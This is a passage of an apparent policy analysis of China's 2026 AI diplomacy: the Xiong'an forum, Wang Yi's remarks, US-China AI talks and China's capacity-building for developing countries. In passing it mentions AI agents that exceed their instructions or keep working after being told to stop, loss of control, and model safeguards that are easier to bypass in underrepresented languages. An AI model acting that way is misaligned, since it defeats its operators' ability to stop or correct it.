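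This last example is perhaps the most important, because the harm can occur without an attacker. Police can pursue someone who uses a model to steal data, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is a problem for the developer who trained it and the company that gave it access. Pan concluded that countries needed to coordinate more, but he did not propose a rule for either kind of threat. Hu does not report whether Pan discussed a difficulty in his own position. When developers publish a model openly, a clinic in Malawi can use it cheaply, but so can a criminal, who can often remove its safeguards.

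Lyu Deqiang, who heads the Singapore chapter of the Global Responsible AI Council, said that the widening gap in AI between countries made fairness more urgent, and that the forum gave smaller countries a chance to be heard. He also said that major powers, including China, the United States and the EU, largely shape AI governance now. Lyu was apparently just describing the situation, but his remark is in some tension with the GGI, in which China usually speaks as a developing country asking for a larger voice.

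Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and researchers together on AI risks, warned more strongly than the others about AI's dangers. He said AI was spreading so fast that people were coming to tolerate risks they would once have found unacceptable. He wanted common standards and unprecedented international cooperation. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that he also praised the AI governance system China was building and said other countries could learn from it about the cybersecurity risks of advanced agents.

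### The vision document, the research centre and the index

The forum's main text was a "Forum Vision Document", written in the name of participants from 97 countries and international organisations. Xinhua published it in full after the forum closed. Governments did not issue a joint statement. The document is not binding, and Xinhua's version has no list of signatories or account of how the participants approved it. The organisers probably wrote most of it, since the forum had 400 participants and a busy three-day schedule.

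The seventh of the document's ten points is about AI. In it, the participants call for the UN to be the main platform for governing AI and for all countries to take part equally and effectively. They want developers to build open-source AI responsibly and to share research and technical experience. They also want governments to guard against misuse and to keep AI "always" under human control, so that it develops steadily as well as fast. They do not mention testing, inspections or limits on particular systems.

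Two sentences on cyberspace, in the ninth point, are also relevant to AI. The participants ask states to respect each other's digital sovereignty, a phrase missing from China's 2023 AI initiative. They also write that "small circles" cannot replace global governance, which echoes China's complaints about American-led groups. The participants then thank China for its contribution and say they are willing to carry out the GGI together. All this is so close to official Chinese positions that the document is weak evidence of what 97 countries and organisations think, and better evidence of what the organisers wanted their guests to endorse.

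The participants also welcomed several new bodies and programs, including an international committee of expert advisers, a research network on trade rules for the Global South, a dialogue between Chinese and foreign media about the GGI, and a lecture series. They hoped the forum would continue, although Xinhua reported no date for another. Chinese and foreign guests made more than 450 suggestions for reform, according to an incomplete count in Xinhua's closing report. Xinhua described the topics only broadly, so it is hard to tell how many of the suggestions concerned AI or whether any conflicted with Chinese policy.

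The foreign ministry published a long readout of Wang's speech, but no full text seems to have followed. Xinhua reported that the research centre would study major questions in theory and practice, but did not say who would run it, where it would be or when it would start. As of early December 2026, six weeks after the forum, there seems to be no news of the centre's work or of a published index, though it is too soon to call either a failure.

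A Global Governance Index could be useful or close to worthless, depending on what the centre counts. Wang did not explain whether it would score countries, institutions or something else. If it ranked countries by their respect for international law, the United States would do badly on a measure that counted sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. China would lose points if the index counted compliance with international tribunals, because it rejected the 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Readers could judge the ranking only if the centre published its method and data.

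### Who reported on the forum

Nearly all the available accounts come from Chinese state or party media: Xinhua, the People's Daily, the Global Times, China News Service and the broadcaster CCTV. Outlets outside China appear to have covered the forum very little. Sputnik published a short item on Miailhe, but it was in Chinese and relayed an interview he had given to Chinese media, so it is not an independent account of the forum. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman met Wang on the sidelines in Xiong'an, but the report of that meeting in Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026) is also Chinese.

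This matters little for the official announcements, since a government is a good source on what it has promised. It matters more for the discussions. The guests quoted in the Chinese reports are almost all positive, and some sound remarkably alike. Otorbaev told the People's Daily that reform did not mean tearing down the international order or setting up a separate system outside it. A former Egyptian deputy foreign minister told CCTV nearly the same thing, and both quotes use the same Chinese idiom about building a new stove. Both men were repeating a point that China makes about the GGI. They may well agree with it, but translators or editors could also have made their words more alike.

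Bhandari's remarks give a different impression depending on which ones are quoted. In the People's Daily, she said that the GGI pointed the way for reform. CCTV also quoted her as saying that such initiatives work only if every country really takes part, openly and with mutual respect, and keeps its commitments. She thought success should be measured by whether people's lives improve.

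## What did Wang Yi say about AI, and what did he ask of the United States?

Apart from announcing the progress report on China's AI capacity-building, Wang Yi spent one sentence of his Xiong'an keynote on AI, about how all countries should govern it. The same day, he talked with two American guests, the financier John Thornton and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, about what China and the United States could do together on AI. What he told them is not entirely consistent with the keynote.

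### The sentence in the keynote

According to the Chinese readout, Wang asked countries to take a people-centred approach to AI, use it for good and soon form an AI governance framework with broad consensus. He also asked them to ensure that people control this "frontier technology" and benefit from it.

"People-centred" translates *yi ren wei ben*, literally "taking people as the root". It is one of the five GGI principles, and Chinese leaders have used the phrase about domestic policy for more than twenty years. The phrase excludes very little, since a hospital using AI to read scans and a police force using it to track protesters could both claim to be serving people. The phrase next to it, *xiangshang xiangshan*, means roughly "upward and towards good", and Chinese officials usually translate it as "AI for good".

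*Kuangjia*, or "framework", is a looser word than "treaty" or "organisation". It could mean a General Assembly resolution, a set of technical standards, a binding convention or a mixture of these. Wang wanted it *zaori*, "at an early date", a standard diplomatic phrase that does not commit anyone to a particular year. For financial reform, he could point in the same speech to a timetable that governments had already agreed, but he mentioned none for AI. "Broad consensus" is *guangfan gongshi*, the phrase he had used in New York in May, so he again left open how many objections would be enough to block a framework.

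The sentence ends with two parallel four-character phrases. *Shou kong yu ren* means "controlled by people", where *ren* means humans as opposed to machines. *Zao fu yu min* means "benefiting the people", and *min* suggests the general public.

Wang did not specify which human beings should be in control. An engineer who can shut a model down has control over it, and so does a company that decides which requests it refuses or a ministry that censors its answers. An AI agent that kept working after its operator told it to stop would fail Wang's standard on any reading. But a government could also cite the phrase to justify close political supervision of chatbots, which has little to do with the danger of an agent that won't stop.

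Xinhua's English report on the keynote is shorter. It says Wang called for an AI governance structure "based on general consensus soon" but leaves out the people-centred approach and human control, so it doesn't explain what China wanted an agreement on AI to achieve.

Xinhua's English report on the keynote probably left out the phrase about human control to save space. It also omits Wang's complaint about "unilateral bullying" and his proverb about protectionism. Less than an hour earlier, Xinhua had published an English report on the meeting with Thornton and Friedman that mentions human control in its first sentence, so the agency was not hiding the phrase from foreign readers. The Chinese readout is still the better source for the keynote.

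### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Most of Wang's sentence comes from Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai three months earlier. Xinhua published the full Chinese text, and the overlap is clear in translation.

| Wang in Xiong'an, 23 October | Xi in Shanghai, 17 July |
|---|---|
| People-centred, for good | The same phrase |
| Form an AI governance framework with broad consensus at an early date | Form a global governance framework with broad consensus at an early date |
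| People control this frontier technology | AI always remains under human control |
| It benefits the people | This frontier technology better benefits human society |

Xi was also reusing existing phrases. Two weeks earlier, Vice President Han Zheng had talked of a global AI governance system based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *China to promote forging of widely-accepted global AI governance system* (2026), and the June white paper has similar wording. The human-control phrase goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. This was settled official language by October, so Wang's sentence is good evidence of China's position but not of a change in it.

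Wang made some small changes to Xi's wording. He dropped "always" from the phrase on human control. Although he had put the UN's central role first among his five tasks, he left the UN out of the sentence on the framework, where Xi had asked for "true multilateralism" and an important UN role. Xi's "important" was a little weaker than Wang's wording in May, when Wang wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Xi may have wanted to leave room for the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement governments had signed the day before he spoke.

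The speech covers what China wants in much more detail than the keynote. Xi opened with questions, including how humans should live with machines once machines begin to think, and then made four proposals.

The first was openness. Xi encouraged open-source development and shared research. He said that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, presumably meaning robots, vehicles and factories. He wanted countries to use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones.

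Xi's second proposal was about safety. He said that AI should be a tool humanity can trust, and that countries should take seriously both the risks inherent in AI and those that derive from it. The first kind would include a model giving a false drug dosage, and the second would include fraud using cloned voices. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. These measures are more practical than anything in Wang's sentence, although Xi did not say whether countries should each build their own system or share one.

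He added that countries should jointly oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but American officials cite national security to justify their controls on chip exports to China. A government that endorsed the whole safety proposal would therefore also endorse a criticism of those controls.

Xi's third proposal, on culture, was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and that the "common values of all humanity" should shape AI's values. Chinese officials use that phrase in place of "universal values", which they associate with Western pressure. The problem is real, because a model trained mainly on English text may give rather American answers to a question about marriage or religion in Indonesia. But Xi did not explain who would decide what the common values require when a Chinese user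 and a Danish user disagree, for example about criticising a government.

Wang's "framework" came from the fourth proposal. Xi asked countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help the Global South so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice". The concept paper had used similar language about the underrepresentation of developing countries.

Xi also made three promises for the next five years:

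- 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries.
- AI application centres for six groups of states: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the SCO and BRICS.
- An AI weather-warning system, named after the sea goddess Mazu, in 30 countries.

Outsiders can count these offers, which is unusual in China's texts on AI. The training offer is fairly small, at about 1,000 places a year for some 130 developing countries, or roughly eight per country.

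Near the end, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against *shikong*, or loss of control. AI researchers use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Xi did not define the term and may have meant something looser, but he treated loss of control as a possibility that countries had to prepare for. Wang made no equivalent statement in October.

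### The meeting with Thornton and Friedman

Thornton co-chairs the board of trustees of the Asia Society, a New York organisation that promotes ties between the United States and Asia, and is a former president of Goldman Sachs. Neither he nor Friedman could negotiate for the American government, but both are well connected. Wang could expect officials in Washington to read what he told them, particularly because Xinhua published it within hours.

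Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports Wang saying that the two countries have "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together. He said they should keep it under human control and make sure that it benefits people. He also wanted them to go beyond guarding against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", so that AI would promote common prosperity and safeguard common security. The last part again comes from Xi's July speech.

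The two countries' capability is fairly easy to establish, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced models. Wang's claim about their responsibility is more interesting, because he put China beside the United States as one of two countries with a special duty, rather than among the developing countries.

The Chinese wording is also slightly firmer than the English. The headline of *王毅会见桑顿、弗里德曼* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, uses the verb *guankong* ("manage and control"). Xinhua's English version uses "govern", the usual translation of a different word, *zhili*. Wang may therefore have been asking for more restraint than the English implies.

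Wang's request was very general. He did not name a rule, a standard or a type of system for the two countries to discuss first. Xinhua's report mentions neither the UN nor chip controls, which might have been an obvious grievance to raise with American visitors.

According to Xinhua, Thornton and Friedman congratulated China on Xi's visit to the United States the month before and hoped the two countries would cooperate more on AI and "provide important public goods for the world". Xinhua did not quote either man directly. Wang had just described the GGI as an important public good, so either the guests were repeating his phrase or Xinhua had put their remarks into its own vocabulary. Any account they write themselves would be better evidence of what they think.

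Friedman (2026) returned to the wider subject soon afterwards in *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, a column that the Uruguayan newspaper El País published in Spanish on 18 November. He predicted that the United States and China would fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027. The column describes AI as both an astonishing opportunity for humanity and an unprecedented threat, in more urgent terms than the polite exchange Xinhua described.

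### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Wang asked for something the two governments had already begun. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and late on the last night the White House published a list of results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and have a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

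"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the agreement is not limited to such systems. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The White House also expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put it "in" November. Otherwise the texts match closely, so the two governments had evidently agreed on most of the wording in advance.

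The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into the network of an American power utility. Officials in Washington would need to know quickly whether Beijing had ordered an attack or the developer had lost control of its product, because the two cases would require very different responses. A call might settle that within an hour, if the Americans believed the answer. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

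However, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats when they met in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Early warning is harder to get than a reply to a phone call, because a government that reports an accident with its own model also reveals something about what the model can do, which both countries regard as sensitive.

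Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. This seems right, since officials who have never met are unlikely to trust each other's word in the first hour of an emergency.

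The leaders also talked about AI's dangers differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report. Wang's October message was consistent with what Xi had told the Americans on this point.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he described it in more than one way. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major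 operation should start without a human being involved.

If a person had to take part in "any" military decision, that would include a drone's choice to fire on a single truck. Few commanders would call that a "major" operation, so under the narrower wording a person could approve the campaign and leave thousands of individual targets to software.

"Involved" is also a weaker term than "in charge", which Udinmwen (2026) uses in the headline *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but not really in charge. Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

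Other accounts of the meeting differ from Bessent's but do not contradict it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China's wording is about AI in general, while Bessent's was about weapons and war. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

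The lack of a text matters because an earlier, narrower promise had one. In November 2024, after a meeting in Lima, the White House recorded that President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's description is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but that description depends on one official's memory of a conversation. Agreeing would also have been easy for China, which had already called in its white paper for weapon systems to stay under human control at all times.

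Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. He may be right about the launch of a major operation, where both sides have an obvious interest in avoiding a machine's mistake. Wang's shared rules and standards are harder to separate from the competition, because they would affect what companies in both countries could build and sell.

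APEC is another possible route for such rules. At their 2025 meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, in which the United States and China both took part, APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. China chose openness, innovation and cooperation as its APEC priorities for 2026. APEC works by consensus and its decisions are not binding, so it suits broad commitments better than strict limits. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

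### Can two countries draft rules for everyone?

The GGI's first principle is that every state should take part in global decisions as an equal. Wang suggested to Thornton and Friedman that China and the United States discuss rules that would apply globally. Whether his suggestion is compatible with that principle depends a good deal on what the two countries do with the results of their discussions.

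One can argue that they are. Wang proposed a discussion, and a draft by two governments does not bind the other 191 members of the UN. In his keynote he had asked major countries to set an example, and the two governments could do so by agreeing to restrain their own companies first. Some questions are also mainly for China and the United States to settle. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 took no rights from other states and made most of them safer.

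There is also a practical argument for the United States and China, the two main producers of advanced AI, to act without waiting for 193 states to agree, because the technology would probably change several times before they did. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. He thinks full treaties are premature because the two do not yet agree on which risks are the most serious, but that doing nothing is worse, since a model that helps terrorists is dangerous wherever its developer is based. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss.

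But the GGI texts criticize this approach when other countries take it. Xi's objection to "house rules" and the vision document's warning about "small circles" would both apply to a pair of countries. Chinese officials have also long rejected the idea of a "G2" in which Beijing and Washington would run the world together.

Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage that a later vote does not remove. If the two governments agreed that nobody should openly publish a model above a certain level of hacking skill, they would have chosen the danger, the test and the threshold. A ministry in Kenya that relied on free Chinese models might have preferred a higher threshold, or money for its own defences. By the time it saw the text, American and Chinese companies might already be following the rule and withholding models the ministry would have used. Taking the draft to APEC first would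 not help Kenya, because APEC has no African members.

The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both sides. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then won changes that improved the treaty, including an article obliging all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it later became nearly universal. But China denounced it at the time as a scheme by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly, and did not join until 1992.

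The objection seems stronger for anything that Wang would call globally applicable, unless other states can still change the draft when they receive it. He could have answered much of it by saying that China and the United States would take their proposals to the UN's new dialogue on AI and accept amendments there, but Xinhua did not report him saying so. The objection does not apply to an incident channel, which governs only how two governments talk to each other. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI falls between these two cases. Many countries have armed forces that will use AI and could reasonably want a say in what human involvement means, but so far they have no text to comment on.

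## What has China's AI capacity-building for developing countries delivered?

At Xiong'an, China released a report on the first two years of its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, a programme to help developing countries with AI that Wang Yi presented at the UN in September 2024. Chinese officials have described a handful of workshops, most of them about a week long, and have made larger promises for the next five years. Chinese companies have also published powerful models that anyone can download, and these have probably reached many more people than the official programme.

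### The 2024 action plan

Wang presented the plan in New York at a meeting that China hosted with Zambia. More than 80 countries attended, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host UN High-Level Meeting*. The audience was already sympathetic, since 143 states had co-sponsored China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted that July, according to Wang's *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024).

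China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) sets five aims:

1. Connect AI and digital infrastructure across countries, so that the Global South can "truly access AI".
2. Apply AI in industry, farming, climate work and conservation.
3. Train specialists and teach the public about AI.
4. Make data more secure and more diverse, partly to reduce racism and other bias in AI systems.
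5. Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, with joint risk assessments and compatible standards under the UN.

China listed ten actions of its own. It offered to build joint laboratories and infrastructure, develop models for areas such as health care and education, create language data, and share its methods for testing and certifying AI. Eight of the ten actions begin with "China is ready to", so in practice a country that wants a laboratory has to ask for one and negotiate the terms. The other two are firmer promises about training, and only one has a number and a deadline: ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

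The plan has no budget. China called on "all parties" to invest more in capacity-building but did not say how much it would spend itself.

### The progress report and the workshops

The progress report should be the best source on whether China kept these promises, but its full text does not seem to be readily available, and the official summaries contain no totals for courses, trainees, countries, laboratories, computing power or money. The fullest summary came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, at a press briefing on 26 October 2026. According to Xinhua, Guo said that the report reviewed two years of results, experience and "vivid" cases. He said its main message was that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal, which countries should reach through open-source cooperation based on their needs, with models, data and trained people supplied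 together.

Other Chinese sources mention at least three workshops. According to Wang, China and the UN Secretariat held the first in Shanghai in September 2024, with participants from nearly 40 countries. The second, at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025, had 37 participants from 35 developing countries, according to China Daily (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described another, in October 2025, as a concrete step in carrying out the action plan.

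The most recent workshop opened at Peking University on 7 September 2026 and lasted six days. Representatives of 37 countries took part in discussions and site visits, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

Several of these workshops are linked to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which Wang proposed along with the action plan. China and Zambia lead this informal group of UN members, which is separate from the Group of Friends of Global Governance. *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives taking part. Fu also announced that the group would hold a regional workshop in Zhejiang province for Africa and the Asia-Pacific,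 together with the UN's economic and social department.

China may have met its target of ten events even though Fu counted only three workshops, because Fu's count covered only the group's own events and other parts of the Chinese government also run courses. For example, the science ministry hosted a two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 countries, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University. That course came after the deadline, but there may have been similar ones before it. China could show whether it met the target by publishing a list of the ten events.

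The group trained nearly 200 people in two years, or about 100 a year. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised in July 2026 come to about 1,000 a year, roughly ten times the group's pace. The gap is smaller if ministries already train many people outside the group.

The number of places is also a poor guide to what people will learn. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) describes them as places in "training and seminar programs" but does not say how long these will last. An official can learn in six days what questions to ask a company that wants to sell an AI system to a hospital. An engineer needs months of practice to run and adapt a large model reliably. Both kinds of training are useful, but 1,000 officials on short visits would do much less for a country's technical independence than 1,000 engineers on year-long courses, and China could count either group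 towards its target.

### The regional centres and the July 2026 cooperation plan

In July, Xi promised six regional AI application centres, including one for the SCO. The SCO already has the centre that Pan Jingyu runs, so the promise seems to include something China had already begun. The appointment of a director shows that China followed up on the Tianjin offer, but it is unclear how many SCO members use the centre, or for what.

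On the day Xi spoke in Shanghai, China's state planning agency and other departments released a broader plan for cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight parts as data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial uses, talent, standards, governance and ethics. Much of the plan repeats the 2024 one. The Chinese text published by Beijing News has eight short paragraphs and includes no sums of money, deadlines or named partner countries.

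Some parts are new or more specific. The departments want to set up "trusted data spaces" in certain fields so that organisations in different countries can exchange data under agreed controls. They also want to build collections of text in many languages. They propose shared job standards and certificates for AI skills, which could help a technician trained in one country find work in another. They want countries to work together on AI's effects on employment and to share information about cyber threats.

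The most valuable offer may be computing power. The departments say China will provide developing countries with *puhui* computing services. *Puhui* suggests wide and affordable access but does not mean free. China could build data centres abroad or let foreign users connect to machines in China, and the plan does not specify which it intends to do. Connecting to machines in China would be quicker and cheaper for a country with unreliable electricity, but its data might then leave the country, and a Chinese company or ministry could cut off the service.

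### What a country gains from running a Chinese model

A country can download a model's weights without joining a Chinese programme. A university in Ghana, for example, can then run the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot switch off that copy or raise the price of using it. A hospital that runs the model itself can keep patient records on site. Engineers can train the model further on local material, and they can keep the old version if they prefer it to a later release.

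Chinese companies have published many open-source models. Users worldwide have downloaded them more than 10 billion times, according to an article from the state-run Economic Daily that Xinhua carried in November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family, which has more than 470 models, accounts for over 4 billion of these downloads, according to the article. It also reports that developers in Africa and Latin America are using Qwen to overcome language barriers and build applications suited to local needs.

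These figures show great interest but not how many people benefit, because a software company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times and a single download may serve a whole hospital in Nairobi. The article does not break the totals down by country or name any African or Latin American application.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) groups what countries need to use AI into four categories: connectivity, computing power, context (including suitable data) and competency (skills). Free model weights don't directly provide any of these, but they make each more useful.

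Hardware is the most obvious obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) called it the world's largest open-source model in August 2026. Even if a developer compresses each parameter to half a byte, the files take up about 1.4 terabytes. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model would take 18 of them, and serving many users at once would take more. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need steady power, cooling, and staff who can fix the system when it fails.

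Most countries do not need a model of that size for most purposes. The Qwen family includes models small enough to run on a laptop. In a November 2026 brief, the UN's scientific panel on AI recommended that countries consider adapting openly available models or building narrow systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel said countries could adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It also found that data has the most value for reuse but attracts the least investment.

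Suppose a clinic in Zambia wants a system that records patients' symptoms in Bemba. Its developers could start with a small Chinese model, collect and check a few thousand Bemba examples, and rent chips for the extra training. Native speakers would then test whether the system confuses one symptom with another. The model is free, but the clinic has to pay local people for most of the remaining work. A grant for collecting Bemba medical data might help with this much more than a week's workshop in Beijing would.

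Testing also matters for safety. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, in which a group of UN staff called the UN Innovation Network summarises the same brief, reports large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages. It adds that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that refuses in English or Mandarin to explain how to make a poison might therefore answer in Bemba. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, said at a conference in Wuzhen in November that developing countries should set up ways to assess risks even if they have little computing power. China offered in 2024 to share its testing methods, which would help, but Guo did not mention testing in his summary of the progress report.

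Users of a published model also have little influence over the next one. Moonshot and Alibaba decide what data to train on, which languages to favour and what the model should refuse to discuss. Chinese models often avoid or slant answers on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Engineers elsewhere can change some of this with further training, if they notice it, but they cannot make a company publish its next model. A country that has built its services on free weights would gradually fall behind if companies stopped releasing new ones.

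Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at China's foreign ministry, said that AI should not merely reflect the culture of one region or country (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, 2026). He also said that China was helping countries develop models in their own languages and that these models performed well. If so, this would do much to address the problem, but he did not name a model, a language or a country.

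### The argument for digital sovereignty

At the October briefing, Guo explained why China treats AI training as part of global governance. In Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), he calls AI a "litmus test" of whether the global system works. He argues that the system cannot become fairer unless Global South countries become more capable together and have a stronger voice. China therefore wants states to respect each other's digital sovereignty and every country to have the basic capabilities to develop AI independently.

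Training could bring developing countries' real influence over AI rules closer to their formal equality at the UN. If nobody in a country's delegation can interpret the results of a model's safety tests, the delegation has to rely on another government or a company to interpret them. It can still vote, but it cannot easily tell whether a proposed rule would protect its people or merely protect an established company from competition.

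Guo's claim about capabilities is less definite in Chinese than in English. In Xinhua's translation, he says that each state has "the right to possess the foundational capabilities" it needs to develop AI on its own. In the Chinese report, he says that all countries *ying huode* ("should obtain") these capabilities, without using the word for "right". A right normally implies that somebody has a duty, so if Laos had a right to basic AI capabilities, it could reasonably ask who must provide them. The Chinese wording expresses only a hope, which would make any help from China generosity. Guo did not identify anyone with a duty in either version.

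"Foundational capabilities" could also mean very different things depending on whether a country adapts existing models or trains its own. Fifty trained engineers and a well-kept collection of local data might be enough to adapt a model. Training a large one from scratch requires a big data centre and a supply of advanced chips, which few countries can afford. The UN panel's advice suggests that adapting existing models, the cheaper option, is often good enough.

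Downloadable models fit well with digital sovereignty because a government that runs a model itself can decide where the data goes. But that sovereignty belongs to the state. Control over the data can keep patients' records from a foreign company, but it could also help a ministry read citizens' conversations with a chatbot. Other governments that had promised to respect the country's digital sovereignty would find it harder to object. Guo discussed the rights of countries but not what protects people from their own governments.

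### Results so far, and the charge of dependence

Nearly all the figures Chinese officials have given measure activity: meetings, workshops, participants and promised places. Officials have been much vaguer about results. A year after the action plan's launch, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it had "extensively empowered" a range of fields. With the July 2026 plan, China released ten stories about its AI cooperation, the third such collection in three years. Such stories can show that a project exists and that somebody likes it, but China presumably leaves out failed projects. Foreign officials have also praised the workshops, though China Daily's examples come from guests speaking at an opening event.

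Neither Fu's speech nor Guo's briefing cites an outside evaluation. Evaluators could do a useful one without much difficulty. They could ask people who attended the 2024 Shanghai workshop what they have done since, and whether their ministries have hired engineers, written testing rules or started a service that people still use. They could then compare the answers with those of similar officials who did not attend. The UN Innovation Network's summary similarly notes that "compute, models and training numbers tell only part of the story", and that countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI.

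Such results are possible, since the UN panel found documented benefits from AI systems built for specific tasks in health and farming. Mazu, the AI weather-warning system that Xi promised to bring to 30 countries, is probably China's best chance of showing one. Forecasters could measure how much earlier warnings arrive and how many are false alarms. Xi made the promise only in July, so it would be unfair to expect such results yet. Other programmes are also young. The UN's development agency, UNDP (2026), reported in October that it and the African Development Bank were only now moving their AI 10 Billion Initiative "from launch to delivery".

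Critics of technology aid worry that it creates customers rather than independent users. The UN Secretary-General (2025) warned in a report on funding for AI capacity-building that, without deliberate help, many countries might become only consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. The worry applies to any large supplier, though he was not writing about China. If a ministry trains its staff on one company's tools, stores its records in that company's cloud and buys chips that work best with that company's software, leaving after five years may cost more than staying, even if the price has doubled.

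China's own plans lend some support to this charge. In 2024 China offered to "deepen international cooperation on AI industry and supply chain" and named Chinese companies and industry groups as partners in sharing good practice. In the July 2026 plan, the departments want to build cross-border platforms for industrial cooperation. China clearly expects its companies to benefit. It may also benefit politically. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes how Beijing presents itself as a champion of developing countries against Western-dominated technology standards. A government that relies on Chinese machines might hesitate to oppose China when countries negotiate those standards.

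Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, had already answered the charge when he opened the September workshop. He said that the key to capacity-building was helping developing countries acquire the underlying capabilities to develop AI on their own, rather than "unilateral provision". He also warned that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI. That warning has some force, because a country that refuses Chinese technology will often rely on an American supplier instead, and it has more bargaining power if it can choose between the two.

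Liu's answer is fairly convincing for downloaded model weights. If Zambia's clinic grows unhappy with a Chinese model, its developers can spend a few weeks adapting an American or European one with their Bemba data. The answer is weaker for a data centre that only Chinese engineers can maintain, or for computing services that run on machines in China. Before signing an agreement, a government could check whether its own staff could move its data and adapted models to another supplier's machines without Chinese help.

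## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and does it duplicate the UN?

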